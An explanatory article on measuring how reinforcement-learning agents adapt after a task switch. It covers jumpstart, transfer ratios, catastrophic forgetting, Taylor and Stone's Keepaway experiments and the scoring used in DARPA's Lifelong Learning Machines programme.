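# Jumpstart, forward transfer and forgetting: measuring how reinforcement-learning agents adapt when the task changes

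## What changes when a reinforcement-learning agent's task changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Many of the field's best-known successes, in board games, video games and simulated robotics, come from training on one task that stays the same throughout. Outside the laboratory, tasks usually change. A robot's motor wears out, for example, or the goods on a warehouse shelf change shape. Researchers use several scores, including jumpstart, forward transfer and forgetting, to measure how a trained agent responds when its task suddenly changes.

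### Agents, rewards and learning curves

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, describes this interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

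The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards over time. In the simplest version, the return is r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T over a fixed number of steps. Many algorithms instead multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99: an agent that earns a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. Two agents that always reach the same goal can therefore have different returns if one takes longer.

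Interaction usually comes in episodes, such as one game or one attempt at parking a car, after which the environment resets. Researchers summarise an agent's performance either as its average return per episode or as its success rate, the share of episodes in which it reaches the goal. A success rate runs from 0 to 1 on every task, but it ignores near misses. Returns have no common scale, and 300 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) normalises them to the same 0-to-1 range before comparing tasks.

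A learning curve plots performance against training experience, which researchers normally count in environment steps. To draw one, they pause training at regular intervals and run evaluation episodes from which the agent does not learn. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the manual for the Stable-Baselines3 software library, recommends 5 to 20 test episodes at each pause, in a separate copy of the environment. During training, most algorithms add random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries things it would otherwise never try, so a curve drawn from training episodes includes that noise and underestimates what the agent can do.

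Each point on the curve is still rough, because a success rate measured over ten test episodes can take only eleven values. Curves also differ from one run to the next, even when only the random seed changes, because the agent gathers its own training data. An agent that behaves badly collects uninformative experience, learns little from it and goes on behaving badly. Stable-Baselines3 therefore advises several runs for any quantitative result. It also warns that performance can drop sharply during training on a task that never changed, so a dip just after a change of task does not by itself prove that the change caused it.

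### Old data and new data

How an algorithm uses past experience matters a great deal once the task changes. OpenAI's *Algorithms*, another chapter of the course, divides the common methods into two families. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), compute each update only from data the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC (soft actor-critic), keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Each entry records an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. Off-policy methods need fewer interactions to learn, but on-policy methods tend to be more stable.

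It may seem odd that an agent can learn from the blunders of its earlier self. It can because off-policy methods train a network to estimate Q*(s, a), the discounted return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The correct estimate satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the expected value, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* concludes that the equation holds for every possible transition, whichever policy produced it, so an agent can learn as well from a clumsy early step as from a skilful late one.

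When the task changes, an agent's replay buffer is still full of records from the old task, which can keep influencing its training for a long time. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in simulated parking, SAC retained its first skill for about 750,000 steps after the first task change, while PPO, which has no replay buffer, lost the skill after the change.

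### What can change, and how suddenly

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as an environment whose rules do not change over time. The states, the actions, the rule for rewards and the rule for how one state leads to the next are all fixed. Any of these may differ between tasks, as may the way the environment produces observations. Three kinds of change matter most for measuring adaptation.

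A change of goal alters the reward rule. For example, a robot arm that has learned to open a drawer might now earn reward for closing it. The arm and drawer still move as before, so what the agent has learned about their mechanics remains true. A change of dynamics alters what actions do but not the goal, as when the floor becomes slippery or a leg stops responding. A change of inputs alters only what the agent observes. CRL Maze, a test environment that Pan and colleagues describe, varies the lighting, textures and objects in a three-dimensional maze. If only the lighting changes, the old behaviour would still work, provided the agent could recognise the situation. Many experiments change all three at once, for instance by replacing one video game with another.

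The kind of change also determines which data in an old replay buffer becomes wrong. A change of goal makes the stored rewards wrong but leaves the next states correct, while a change of dynamics makes the next states wrong. If the agent's input doesn't identify the current task, old and new records contradict each other because the same action in the same state has two different outcomes, and the network can only learn a compromise. If the input does identify the task, both records can be correct, and the old ones serve as rehearsal. A large buffer can therefore reduce forgetting or slow adaptation, depending on whether the input identifies the task.

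Suddenness is a separate matter. Khetarpal and colleagues give a formal definition of each case. Write f(i, t) for any rule of the environment, such as the reward for input i at time t. The rule drifts gradually if some constant C exists such that

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C · |t − t′|

for every input and every pair of times, so that a short interval can bring only a small change. The rule changes piecewise if it equals one fixed function f₀ until time t₀, another fixed function f₁ until t₁, and so on. Those jumps are task switches. Only the piecewise case has a definite moment with a "before" and an "after", which is what scores such as jumpstart need; under steady drift there is no obvious point at which to start the clock. Real situations often fall in between. Khetarpal and colleagues offer the example of a taxi-driving agent whose traffic and customers differ between the morning rush,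 lunchtime and the evening rush, with the same conditions coming round again each day.

A task switch can also be seen as a change in something the agent cannot observe, and the same survey treats this view as equally valid. Any environment that changes over time is mathematically equivalent to an unchanging one with a hidden variable, such as the time or the name of the current task. On this view, the environment's rules never change, and the agent only lacks information. In practice, the experimenter can either tell the agent which task it faces or withhold that information. Pan and colleagues note that some researchers regard only the version with hidden task boundaries as fully continual learning, and call the rest "semi-continual".

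### Task blocks and three questions

In the standard experiment, researchers train a single agent on a sequence of tasks, with a fixed number of steps on task A, then on B, C and D. Each of these stretches is a task block, and the change from one block to the next is a task switch. In the simplest setup, called fine-tuning, the same network keeps training with no protection for old skills. When training pauses for evaluation, researchers test the agent on other tasks as well as the current one. In some designs, these other tasks are only ones the agent has already learned, while other designs include tasks it has not yet encountered.

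If the tests cover all four tasks, they produce a learning curve for each task across the whole sequence. The curve for task C covers two blocks before the agent has trained on C, one block in which it trains only on C, and a last block in which it trains on D. Researchers use this curve to measure how good the agent is at C before training on it, how fast it improves once that training starts, and how much of its skill at C it loses during the block on D. The first measure is called jumpstart and the third is called forgetting. Forward transfer means the starting level in some papers and the speed of improvement in others. Total reward over the whole sequence, the traditional measure, would mix all three together.

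An agent's score just after the switch is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the agent succeeds at C 40% of the time on its first attempts, training on A and B may have helped, or C may be so easy that an untrained network does as well. To find out, researchers train a newly initialised agent on C alone for the same number of steps and use its learning curve as the from-scratch baseline. This baseline can also reveal negative transfer, where earlier experience makes the agent learn C more slowly than a new agent would. Measuring forgetting doesn't require a new agent, since researchers can compare the agent's current skill at C with its own earlier skill.

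Not every study addresses all three questions. According to Pan and colleagues, work labelled "lifelong" mostly stresses quick adaptation to new tasks, and work labelled "continual" mostly stresses keeping the old ones, though many authors use the two words interchangeably. In one common set-up, researchers test the agent only on new tasks, so it could lose every earlier skill without its scores falling.

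### Catastrophic forgetting

Concern about lost skills is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces it to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen and another soon after by Roger Ratcliff. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9 until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five learning trials, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. They called this catastrophic interference, and the name catastrophic forgetting came later.

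The word "catastrophic" distinguishes forgetting in neural networks from the more gradual forgetting seen in people. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers gradually forgot the old pairs. Researchers already knew that new learning disrupts old learning in a network, but they had not appreciated how severely.

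A network of this kind forgets because it stores everything in one shared set of weights. Learning the first set of sums moves the weights to values that work for those sums. Learning the second set moves them to values that work for the new sums, and nothing in the procedure keeps them near a solution for the old ones. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a tiny change in the weights ruins what the network had learned.

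How much a network has forgotten is harder to say, and depends on the test. The early studies checked whether the network could still produce the old answers. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long it took to relearn them, and found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover very quickly. Later work showed that this was not always so. French reports a parallel in rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had completely forgotten it. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them rapidly.

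Forgetting remains a problem in larger networks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another. But a reinforcement-learning agent has several parts, and some can forget while others don't. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examined agents that learn a world model, an internal simulator of their environment, and practise inside it, with a replay buffer that never discards anything. The world model kept essentially everything the researchers could measure about earlier tasks, but the actor, the part that chooses actions, lost the behaviour. With the world model frozen, further reinforcement learning on imagined experience failed to restore a lost skill in all three runs. Training the actor to imitate its own successful imagined attempts restored it in all three,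 without any new steps in the environment. Three runs are few, but the difference between the methods was as large as it could be, and it means that an agent's success rate can fall while it still holds most of the relevant knowledge.

### Keeping old skills and learning new ones

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning. Letting every new experience change the weights freely leads to the forgetting seen in the addition experiment. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old skills (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma, a name that goes back to Carpenter and Grossberg in 1987.

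Tuning can't remove the conflict between stability and plasticity, because the shared weights that cause forgetting also let a network generalise. Training on task B can alter what the agent learned on task A, but what it learned on A can also give it a head start on B. Some early remedies for forgetting forced the network to use only a few of its internal units for each input, so that old and new patterns overlapped less. This reduced forgetting, but it also reduced the network's ability to handle examples it had not seen. A low forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent has learned since. Pan and colleagues observe that early work concentrated on stability, and that plasticity has drawn more attention recently, partly because long training can itself reduce a network's ability to learn. They add limited resources as a third constraint, since a designer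 with unlimited memory could avoid the dilemma by storing all the data and training a separate network for every task.

It is also unclear how much an agent should remember. Khetarpal and colleagues argue that it should weight past experience by how likely that experience is to be relevant again. The taxi agent should retain what it knows about rush hour through the lunchtime lull, because rush hour returns every day. Someone who played tennis as a child and not since will probably play badly, but few would call that a failure of learning. The usual forgetting scores give the same weight to losing a skill whether the agent will need it tomorrow or never again.

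## Five measures of transfer between two tasks

In the simplest task switch, an agent trains on one task and then moves to another. Researchers who study transfer learning, the reuse of experience from one task to help with another, call the first the source task and the second the target task. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys this research and describes five measures of how much training on the source task helps with the target task. Taylor and Stone had already set out these measures in a 2007 paper.

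Each measure compares two learning curves on the target task, one from an agent that has trained on the source task and one from a from-scratch baseline. None of the five involves retesting the agent on the source task, so they can detect negative transfer but not forgetting.

### Comparing two learning curves

Jumpstart is the gap between the curves at the start. Taylor and Stone object that it ignores learning altogether, so it misses cases where an agent starts well and then stops improving. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later used a related comparison, a difference divided by a sum, in its lifelong-learning programme.

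Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen in a small grid world. Their agent first learned to reach a goal that always lay in one room, and then faced a version in which the goal could also appear in a different room. They froze the layers that process the grid and kept training the rest of the network. The agent's learning curve started high, because the agent could already handle the familiar room, and then flattened. Over ten runs, they measured its transfer as −32% relative to training from scratch. They also tested Jump-Start RL, a training method unrelated to the jumpstart score.

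Asymptotic performance is the gap between the two agents' learning curves once both have stopped improving. That point is often hard to identify, especially in tasks with infinitely many states, and reaching it can take prohibitively long. Two agents can also reach the same final level after very different amounts of experience, which matters a great deal when the experience comes from a physical robot that wears out.

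Total reward is all the reward an agent earns while it learns, which is the area under its learning curve. It is higher for agents that start well or improve quickly, but the ranking of two agents can depend on when the experiment stops. Suppose one agent scores 10 per episode from the beginning and never improves, while another scores nothing for 1,000 episodes and 11 per episode after that. The first agent has the higher total until episode 11,000, and the second leads after that. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend total reward for tasks with a well-defined duration.

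Time to threshold is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a performance level fixed in advance. The choice of level is partly arbitrary and can determine the result. If the level is too low, an agent with earlier training may pass it before learning anything on the new task, and if it is too high, the baseline may never reach it. Taylor's doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Inter-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2008), used preliminary experiments to choose levels that no agent reached without some training and that most runs eventually reached. Researchers can also test a range of levels, but this produces a curve of time against threshold, and they usually want one number.

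### The transfer ratio and its zero point

The transfer ratio combines the areas under the two curves:

r = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer

In Taylor and Stone's example, the areas are 1,000 and 500, so r = (1,000 − 500)/500 = 1.0. If every reward were ten times larger, the areas would be 10,000 and 5,000 and the ratio would still be 1.0. But adding 1 point at the end of every episode, whatever the agent did, lowers the ratio even though both agents learn exactly as before. Over 500 episodes, each area grows by 500, to 1,500 and 1,000, and the ratio falls to 0.5.

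Subtracting points distorts the ratio more. If we subtract 1 point per episode, the areas become 500 and 0, and the ratio is undefined. If we subtract 2, they become 0 and −500, and r = −1, even though the agent with transfer did better. Many tasks have negative rewards to begin with. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem that Taylor also used, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 at every step until it reaches the top. All the areas are then negative, so the ratio has the wrong sign.

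The ratio also depends on the length of the experiment. Taylor and Stone consider it most appropriate when the task has a fixed duration or both agents end at the same level. But even with equal final levels, the ratio shrinks towards zero as the experiment runs longer, because the area between the two curves stops growing once they meet, while the area under the baseline keeps growing.

The term "transfer ratio" has two definitions. Two years after the survey, Taylor and Stone's *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* defined it as the total with transfer divided by the total without it, so areas of 1,000 and 500 give 2.0. Transfer succeeds when this ratio is above 1, whereas on the earlier definition it succeeds when the ratio is above 0. A reported ratio of 0.8 could therefore mean a large gain or a loss.

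None of the papers in the 2009 survey used the ratio, although Taylor and Stone hoped more papers would use it. Continual World, a later robot-arm benchmark, uses a related area score with a different denominator. Taylor and Stone did not think any of their five measures allowed fair comparisons between different kinds of task. They considered dividing an algorithm's gain by the gain people get from the same source task, but an experimenter could easily rig this by choosing people who are already good at the target task. Those people would gain almost nothing from the source task, so the algorithm would look impressive even if it performed badly.

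### Charging for the source task

Suppose an agent trains for 15 hours on a source task and then needs 20 hours on a target task instead of 30. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the 15 hours are included. Taylor and Stone distinguish a "target task time" scenario, which counts only the 20 hours, from a "total time" scenario, which counts all 35.

The difference is clearest when the two tasks are identical. Measured by target task time, transfer looks very good because the agent arrives already trained. There is no gain in total time, since the agent could have spent the same hours training on the target task from the start.

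For Taylor, whether to count the time spent training on the source task depends on why the agent trained on it. If a person chose that task only to help the agent learn the target task, the time belongs in the total. If the agent had already learned it for some other useful purpose, the time can be left out. The second case includes an agent that meets an unplanned task switch, because it was already doing its old job when the task changed. Most of the methods that Taylor reviewed relied on a person to choose the source task but ignored the time spent on it, which he called "an awkward merger of the two scenarios".

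The later article by Taylor and Stone lists eight transfer methods and the measures used to evaluate them. Seven were evaluated by total reward, five by jumpstart and none by the transfer ratio. All eight evaluations counted time on the target task, and only two also counted total time.

### One game under several measures

Taylor and Stone advised researchers to report several measures, because a method may do better than another on some and worse on others. Taylor's experiments with Keepaway, a game in the RoboCup soccer simulator, show how much the results can differ between measures.

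In Keepaway, a team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball inside a square while a team of takers tries to win it or kick it out. The keepers earn 1 point for every time step the ball stays in play, so better keepers have longer episodes. The keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold it or pass to a particular teammate, using noisy readings of distances and angles. The takers follow a fixed policy.

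Taylor used three keepers against two takers as the source task and four against three as the target task, both on a field 25 metres square. In the larger game, a keeper tracks 19 measurements instead of 13 and has one more possible pass. The larger game also calls for different play, because a third taker is free to roam and intercept passes, whereas with only two, both have to chase the ball.

The keepers in the source task learned to estimate the return from each action. Taylor copied these estimates into new keepers for the larger game, using a hand-written mapping between the two games. For the extra action, a pass to the third-closest teammate, he used the estimates for a pass to the second-closest. He then measured how long the new keepers took to reach an average of 11.5 seconds per episode over 1,000 episodes. Times are in simulated hours, averaged over at least 25 runs.

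| Episodes on source task | Hours on source task | Hours on target task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 24.99 | 25.02 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.75 | 16.95 | 19.70 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

If training on the source task isn't counted, the best choice in the table is 6,000 source episodes, which cut the time to threshold by 72%. If it is counted, those 6,000 episodes cut the total time by only 2%, and the best choice is 250 episodes, which cut it by 43%.

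To measure jumpstart, Taylor had the new keepers play 1,000 episodes of the larger game without learning. Keepers with no earlier training averaged 8.46 seconds, those with 1,000 source episodes averaged 8.92, and those with 6,000 averaged 9.24. Only the keepers with 6,000 source episodes did significantly better than those with no earlier training. Yet the keepers with 1,000 source episodes still reached the threshold in 45% less time. Taylor's explanation is that the copied estimates were wrong for the larger game but still steered the keepers towards better policies.

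The opposite can happen too. Another experiment used the three-against-two game as the target task and one of two much simpler games as the source task. In Knight Joust, a player tries to cross a grid past an opponent. In Ringworld, which Taylor built from data gathered in Keepaway itself, a player stays put or runs to one of two targets. A program summarised each trained player's behaviour as if-then rules and translated them into Keepaway terms. New keepers had to follow the rules for 100 episodes. After that, following the rules became one more action they could choose. The results are averages over 20 runs of 40 simulated hours, and the ratios come from applying the 2009 formula to Taylor's totals.

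| Source task | Episode length at start (seconds) | Episode length at end (seconds) | Total reward | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 21.6 | 756.7 | n/a |
| Ringworld | 11.9 | 23.0 | 842.0 | 0.11 |
| Knight Joust | 13.8 | 21.8 | 758.5 | 0.002 |

Knight Joust gave the larger jumpstart, 6.0 seconds against 4.1, but its total reward was almost the same as with no transfer. Taylor suspected that its rules taught the keepers something basic, such as staying away from opponents, which is better than acting at random but doesn't lead towards a good policy. He also noted that the keepers still seemed to be improving slowly after 40 hours, so the figures for the end of training are not true asymptotes.

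The ratios in this table also depend on the zero point. Total reward is the sum of the average episode length at each hour, counted from zero seconds, but even untrained keepers hold the ball for 7.8 seconds. If we count only the time beyond that, the ratio for Ringworld rises from 0.11 to 0.20, though the curves are the same.

A further experiment reversed the goal. In Giveaway, the keepers lose a point at every time step, so they do best by letting the takers have the ball. After 3,000 episodes of Giveaway, keepers took 32.9 hours to reach the threshold in the four-against-three game, compared with 30.8 hours from scratch. This is negative transfer, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviation between runs was 9 hours. After only 1,000 episodes of Giveaway, keepers took 27.1 hours, less than the baseline.

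All these figures depend on how well the from-scratch agent learns, and Taylor's own results show that his baseline could have been much better. His keepers took a random action 1% of the time, following earlier research. When he raised this to 5%, keepers starting from scratch reached the threshold in 17.6 hours instead of 30.8, almost as fast as keepers with 1,000 source episodes had at the old setting (17.0 hours). The keepers with source episodes also improved, to 12.8 hours, but the saving from transfer fell from 45% to 27%. A badly tuned from-scratch baseline makes transfer look better than it is in any score that uses one.

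### Thresholds and sunk costs in recent work

Researchers still use these measures, and the same choices still affect the results. He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach, push, slide, and pick up and place objects, sometimes around an obstacle. To transfer between tasks, they copied only the first layer of the critics, the networks that estimate returns, and trained the rest from scratch. They ran each experiment three times and estimated the time to threshold from the plotted learning curves, so their figures are approximate ranges.

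For pushing around an obstacle, an agent that had first learned to reach got to a 70% success rate after about 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 to 700,000 from scratch. The gap is this large partly because the threshold is close to the highest success rate the from-scratch agents reached, as they levelled off at 70% to 75%. They would never have reached an 80% threshold, and the speed-up would have been infinite. For picking and placing without an obstacle, agents took 650,000 to 700,000 steps with transfer and 700,000 to 750,000 without, but such rough readings from three runs can hardly establish a difference. With an obstacle, transfer made picking and placing slower, at 1.5 to 1.6 million steps compared with about 1.3 million.

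The gain in final performance is also hard to determine. On the curves for pushing around an obstacle, transfer raised the plateau by somewhere between 13 and 20 percentage points. In He and colleagues' table of success rates, the gain on the same task is 6 points, from 77% to 83%. They warn that the curves and the table report different measurements.

He and colleagues count only steps on the target task, but they note that the full training total is the sum of the steps on the source, any intermediate task and the target, and they give enough detail to estimate it. Their best sequence for learning to slide around an obstacle started with reaching, then pushing, and needed 400,000 to 600,000 steps on the final task, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 million from scratch. If the earlier tasks ran for their full budgets of 20,000 and 1 million steps, the total is 1.4 to 1.6 million, still clearly fewer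 than from scratch. Going from a harder task to an easier one, learning to pick and place first saved about 2,000 steps on simple reaching. Picking and placing had a budget of 1 million steps, so it would make no sense to learn it just to speed up reaching.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly leave out the time spent on source tasks, citing Taylor and Stone. Their manuscript appeared in April 2026 but describes work finished in June 2021. They generated 100 small crafting tasks, in which an agent gathers materials to make a hammer. For each task, they extracted reusable skills from solutions to the other 99, then let an agent with those skills learn for 100 episodes. Counting the time spent solving 99 tasks against a single target task would make almost any method look bad. They argue that the source-task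 time per target task falls each time an agent reuses the skills. A formula from He and colleagues expresses the same idea: if m target tasks share one source, 1/m of the source-task time is counted against each. This is reasonable as long as the later tasks actually occur, which is easy to arrange in an experiment that generates them.

Vereecken and colleagues mainly compare areas under the reward curve, without dividing by the baseline's area. In a second set of tasks, the agent has to find its way through a series of locked rooms. Skills did not help when there were two rooms. With five rooms, only agents using the new skills had a positive return on average, so the transfer ratio would have had a zero or negative denominator if the baseline were an agent without skills.

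## Jumpstart as forward transfer in DARPA's lifelong-learning programme

In 2018 DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme in which research teams built systems that go on learning after deployment. Taylor could compare his Keepaway agents directly because every score was in seconds, but the DARPA teams worked in different simulated worlds and had no common unit. DARPA wanted to measure progress in all of these worlds in the same way. One of the scores that came out of the programme, called forward transfer, is a form of jumpstart.

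### Five systems without a common scale

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes five systems. The University of Pennsylvania led work on a household robot that searches for furniture in simulated homes. Teledyne's system identified vehicles and traffic signs from a drone, HRL Laboratories' system drove a car and a motorcycle, and Argonne National Laboratory's system explored an open world in search of targets. SRI International's agent played short scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Some of the tasks, including all of Teledyne's, were image classification rather than reinforcement learning.

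Raw scores weren't comparable across tasks because their ranges differed. In StarCraft, an agent might collect between 0 and 200 resources and defeat between 0 and 10 enemy units, while the rewards in another task might range from −100 to 1,000. The evaluation team therefore compared an agent's score on a task only with the same agent's score on that task at another time, or with the score of an agent trained on that task alone. It then averaged these comparisons over tasks to get one number per metric for each run.

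Baker and colleagues wanted to follow the progress of each of the five systems and find its weak points. They weren't looking for the best system, since each environment called for different learning strategies.

### Learning blocks and evaluation blocks

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the experimental design and the formulas. Each run, called a lifetime, alternates task blocks with evaluation blocks, in which the researchers switch learning off and test the agent on every task.

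One example uses two driving tasks, point-to-point driving and following a designated vehicle. The agent begins with 100 test drives on each task. It then trains on point-to-point driving for 5,000 drives, takes both tests again, trains on following for 10,000 drives, and takes both tests a third time. Measuring forward transfer requires the opening tests, because they show how well the agent does at each task before any training in the sequence.

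The researchers also train a "single-task expert" on each task separately. This is close to a from-scratch baseline, but the expert starts from the same state as the lifelong agent, including the effects of any training before deployment. If that training helped with a task, both agents benefit, so comparing them doesn't show the benefit.

### Forward transfer as a contrast

Suppose an agent trains on task A and has not yet trained on task B. Let b be its score on B in the evaluation block before it trains on A, and a its score on B in the evaluation block afterwards. New and colleagues define forward transfer from A to B as

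Contrast(a, b) = (a − b) / (a + b)

If training on A raises the score on B from 10 to 30, forward transfer is 20/40 = 0.5. Zero means training on A did not change the score on B, and a negative value means it made the agent worse at B. As long as no score is negative, the result lies between −1 and 1.

The programme uses the agent's own earlier score as the baseline, whereas Taylor and Stone's jumpstart uses a separate agent that skipped the source task, and the CORA benchmarks use a random policy. The programme's choice makes little difference for the first task block, because the agent hasn't yet trained on any other task in the sequence, but it can matter a lot later. If an agent trains on A, then B, then C, forward transfer from B to C measures only what B added to what the agent had already learned from A. B could be excellent preparation for C and still score near zero if the agent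 had already learned the same skills from A.

The team began with a plain ratio, a/b, assuming that scores at or near zero would be rare. They weren't rare, and a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is tiny. A contrast is still defined when b is zero, but it then equals 1 whatever a is, so an improvement from 0 to 1 counts the same as one from 0 to 100.

Baker and colleagues found contrasts harder to interpret than ratios, so they reported ratios for the five systems. For a single pair of tasks, a ratio r converts to a contrast of (r − 1)/(r + 1). But "no transfer" is 0 as a contrast and 1 as a ratio, the same mismatch as between the two definitions of the transfer ratio. A forward transfer of 0.8 is a ninefold improvement if it's a contrast and a 20% loss if it's a ratio.

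Averaging ratios can also be misleading. If training on A doubles the score on B and halves the score on C, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests positive transfer. The contrasts are 0.33 and −0.33, which average to zero.

### Why a jumpstart, and why only once

Baker and colleagues chose a jumpstart measure because measuring how the whole learning curve changes could take a lot of computing, and because they wanted a single number for each ability where possible. They also thought that a measurement at the start suited a set of widely different systems.

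One of the Pennsylvania team's image classifiers shows what this choice missed. It used META-KFO, a module designed to adapt quickly to new tasks, and scored 3.4 on the programme's measure of learning efficiency, where 1 means no better than a single-task expert. Its forward transfer was exactly 1.00, with a standard deviation of zero, because the researchers measured forward transfer before the module saw any data from the new task and could start adapting.

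A task is new only until the agent trains on it, so each lifetime gives one forward-transfer score per pair of tasks, in one direction. An agent that trains on A, then B, then C provides scores for A to B, A to C and B to C. Measuring transfer from B to A requires another lifetime in which B comes before A, and the score may well be different. Baker and colleagues' text at one point limits the score to the first two tasks in a sequence, but their pseudo-code uses every pair.

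### Why scores run from 1 to 101

New and colleagues recommend putting all scores on a common range before applying any formula. They smooth each learning curve, then find the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores on each version of a task, using data from both the lifelong agent and the single-task expert. They raise scores below the 10th percentile to that value, lower scores above the 90th to that value, and rescale the result to run from 1 to 101.

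The range starts at 1 because a minimum of 0 can make jumpstart scores uninformatively large. With a minimum of 1, the ratio can't exceed 101. But the choice of 1 is arbitrary, and it has a strong effect on the results for tasks where the agent starts near the bottom:

| Score before | Score after | Ratio | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.0 | 0.83 |
| 51 | 61 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Both agents improved by a tenth of the range. If the range ran from 10 to 110 instead, the agent that started at the bottom would go from 10 to 20, and its ratio would be 2 rather than 11. New and colleagues warn that forward transfer depends heavily on initial performance on a task.

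This makes the larger published values less impressive than they look. Forward transfer averaged about 10 for the driving system and 11.7 for the drone system, but on a range of 1 to 101, an agent can get a ratio of 10 by raising its score from 1 to 10, which is still poor. The percentiles also come from the pooled data of the agent and the expert, so a different expert can change the agent's forward transfer, even though the formula for forward transfer has no expert term.

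### Forgetting and the comparison with an expert

Four other scores accompany forward transfer. Performance maintenance measures forgetting. For each task, the researchers take the agent's score just after it trained on that task and subtract it from the score in each later evaluation block, until the agent trains on the task again:

performance maintenance = mean of (later score − score just after training)

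Suppose an agent scores 80 just after training on A, 70 after a block on B and 60 after a block on C. The differences from the first score are −10 and −20, so performance maintenance is −15, an average loss of 15 points on the 1-to-101 range. Zero means no forgetting, but an agent that never learned A would also get about zero, because it had nothing to forget.

Backward transfer is the same contrast as forward transfer, applied to a task the agent already knows. It compares the agent's scores on task A immediately before and after it trains on task B.

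Relative performance compares learning curves:

relative performance = sum of the agent's training scores / sum of the expert's training scores

Both sums cover the same amount of training on the same task. This is essentially the later of Taylor and Stone's two transfer ratios, except that it includes every block on the task, not just the first.

Sample efficiency multiplies two ratios. One compares the highest points of the two smoothed learning curves, and the other compares how long the agents took to get there:

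sample efficiency = (agent's peak / expert's peak) × (expert's time to peak / agent's time to peak)

If the agent peaks at 80 after 2,000 drives and the expert at 100 after 10,000, sample efficiency is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The agent looks four times as efficient, though it never became as good as the expert. The time to peak is also unreliable, because the highest point of a noisy curve can fall almost anywhere on its plateau. Chance could therefore double or halve the score.

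In StarCraft, an early version of SRI's agent had a relative performance of 0.91, so it did slightly worse than the experts over the course of training. But its sample efficiency was 12.2.

### A household robot that transferred well and learned badly

The Pennsylvania team evaluated three versions of its reinforcement-learning system on tasks such as finding a chair or a sink in an apartment. M12 gave the agent extra rewards that the system had learned to generate, which the team hoped would improve transfer. M15 replaced this with a method designed to prevent forgetting, and M18 was a tuned version of M15. The table gives means and standard deviations, with forward and backward transfer as ratios.

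| | M12 | M15 | M18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | 0.89 ± 0.80 | 1.95 ± 0.97 | 3.11 ± 2.36 |
| Performance maintenance | −60.1 ± 21.5 | −14.0 ± 20.5 | 4.4 ± 11.3 |
| Backward transfer | 1.20 ± 1.56 | 1.19 ± 0.16 | 1.11 ± 0.07 |
| Relative performance | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Sample efficiency | 0.66 ± 0.27 | 1.88 ± 1.96 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

M18 transfers well by the jumpstart definition. After it trains on one search task, its score on a task it hasn't trained on is on average about three times what it was before. But over the whole of training it scored 12% less than the single-task experts, so an area-based definition would probably classify the same system as showing negative transfer. The team suggested that realistic, complex environments were harder to learn in than those used in the method's original tests.

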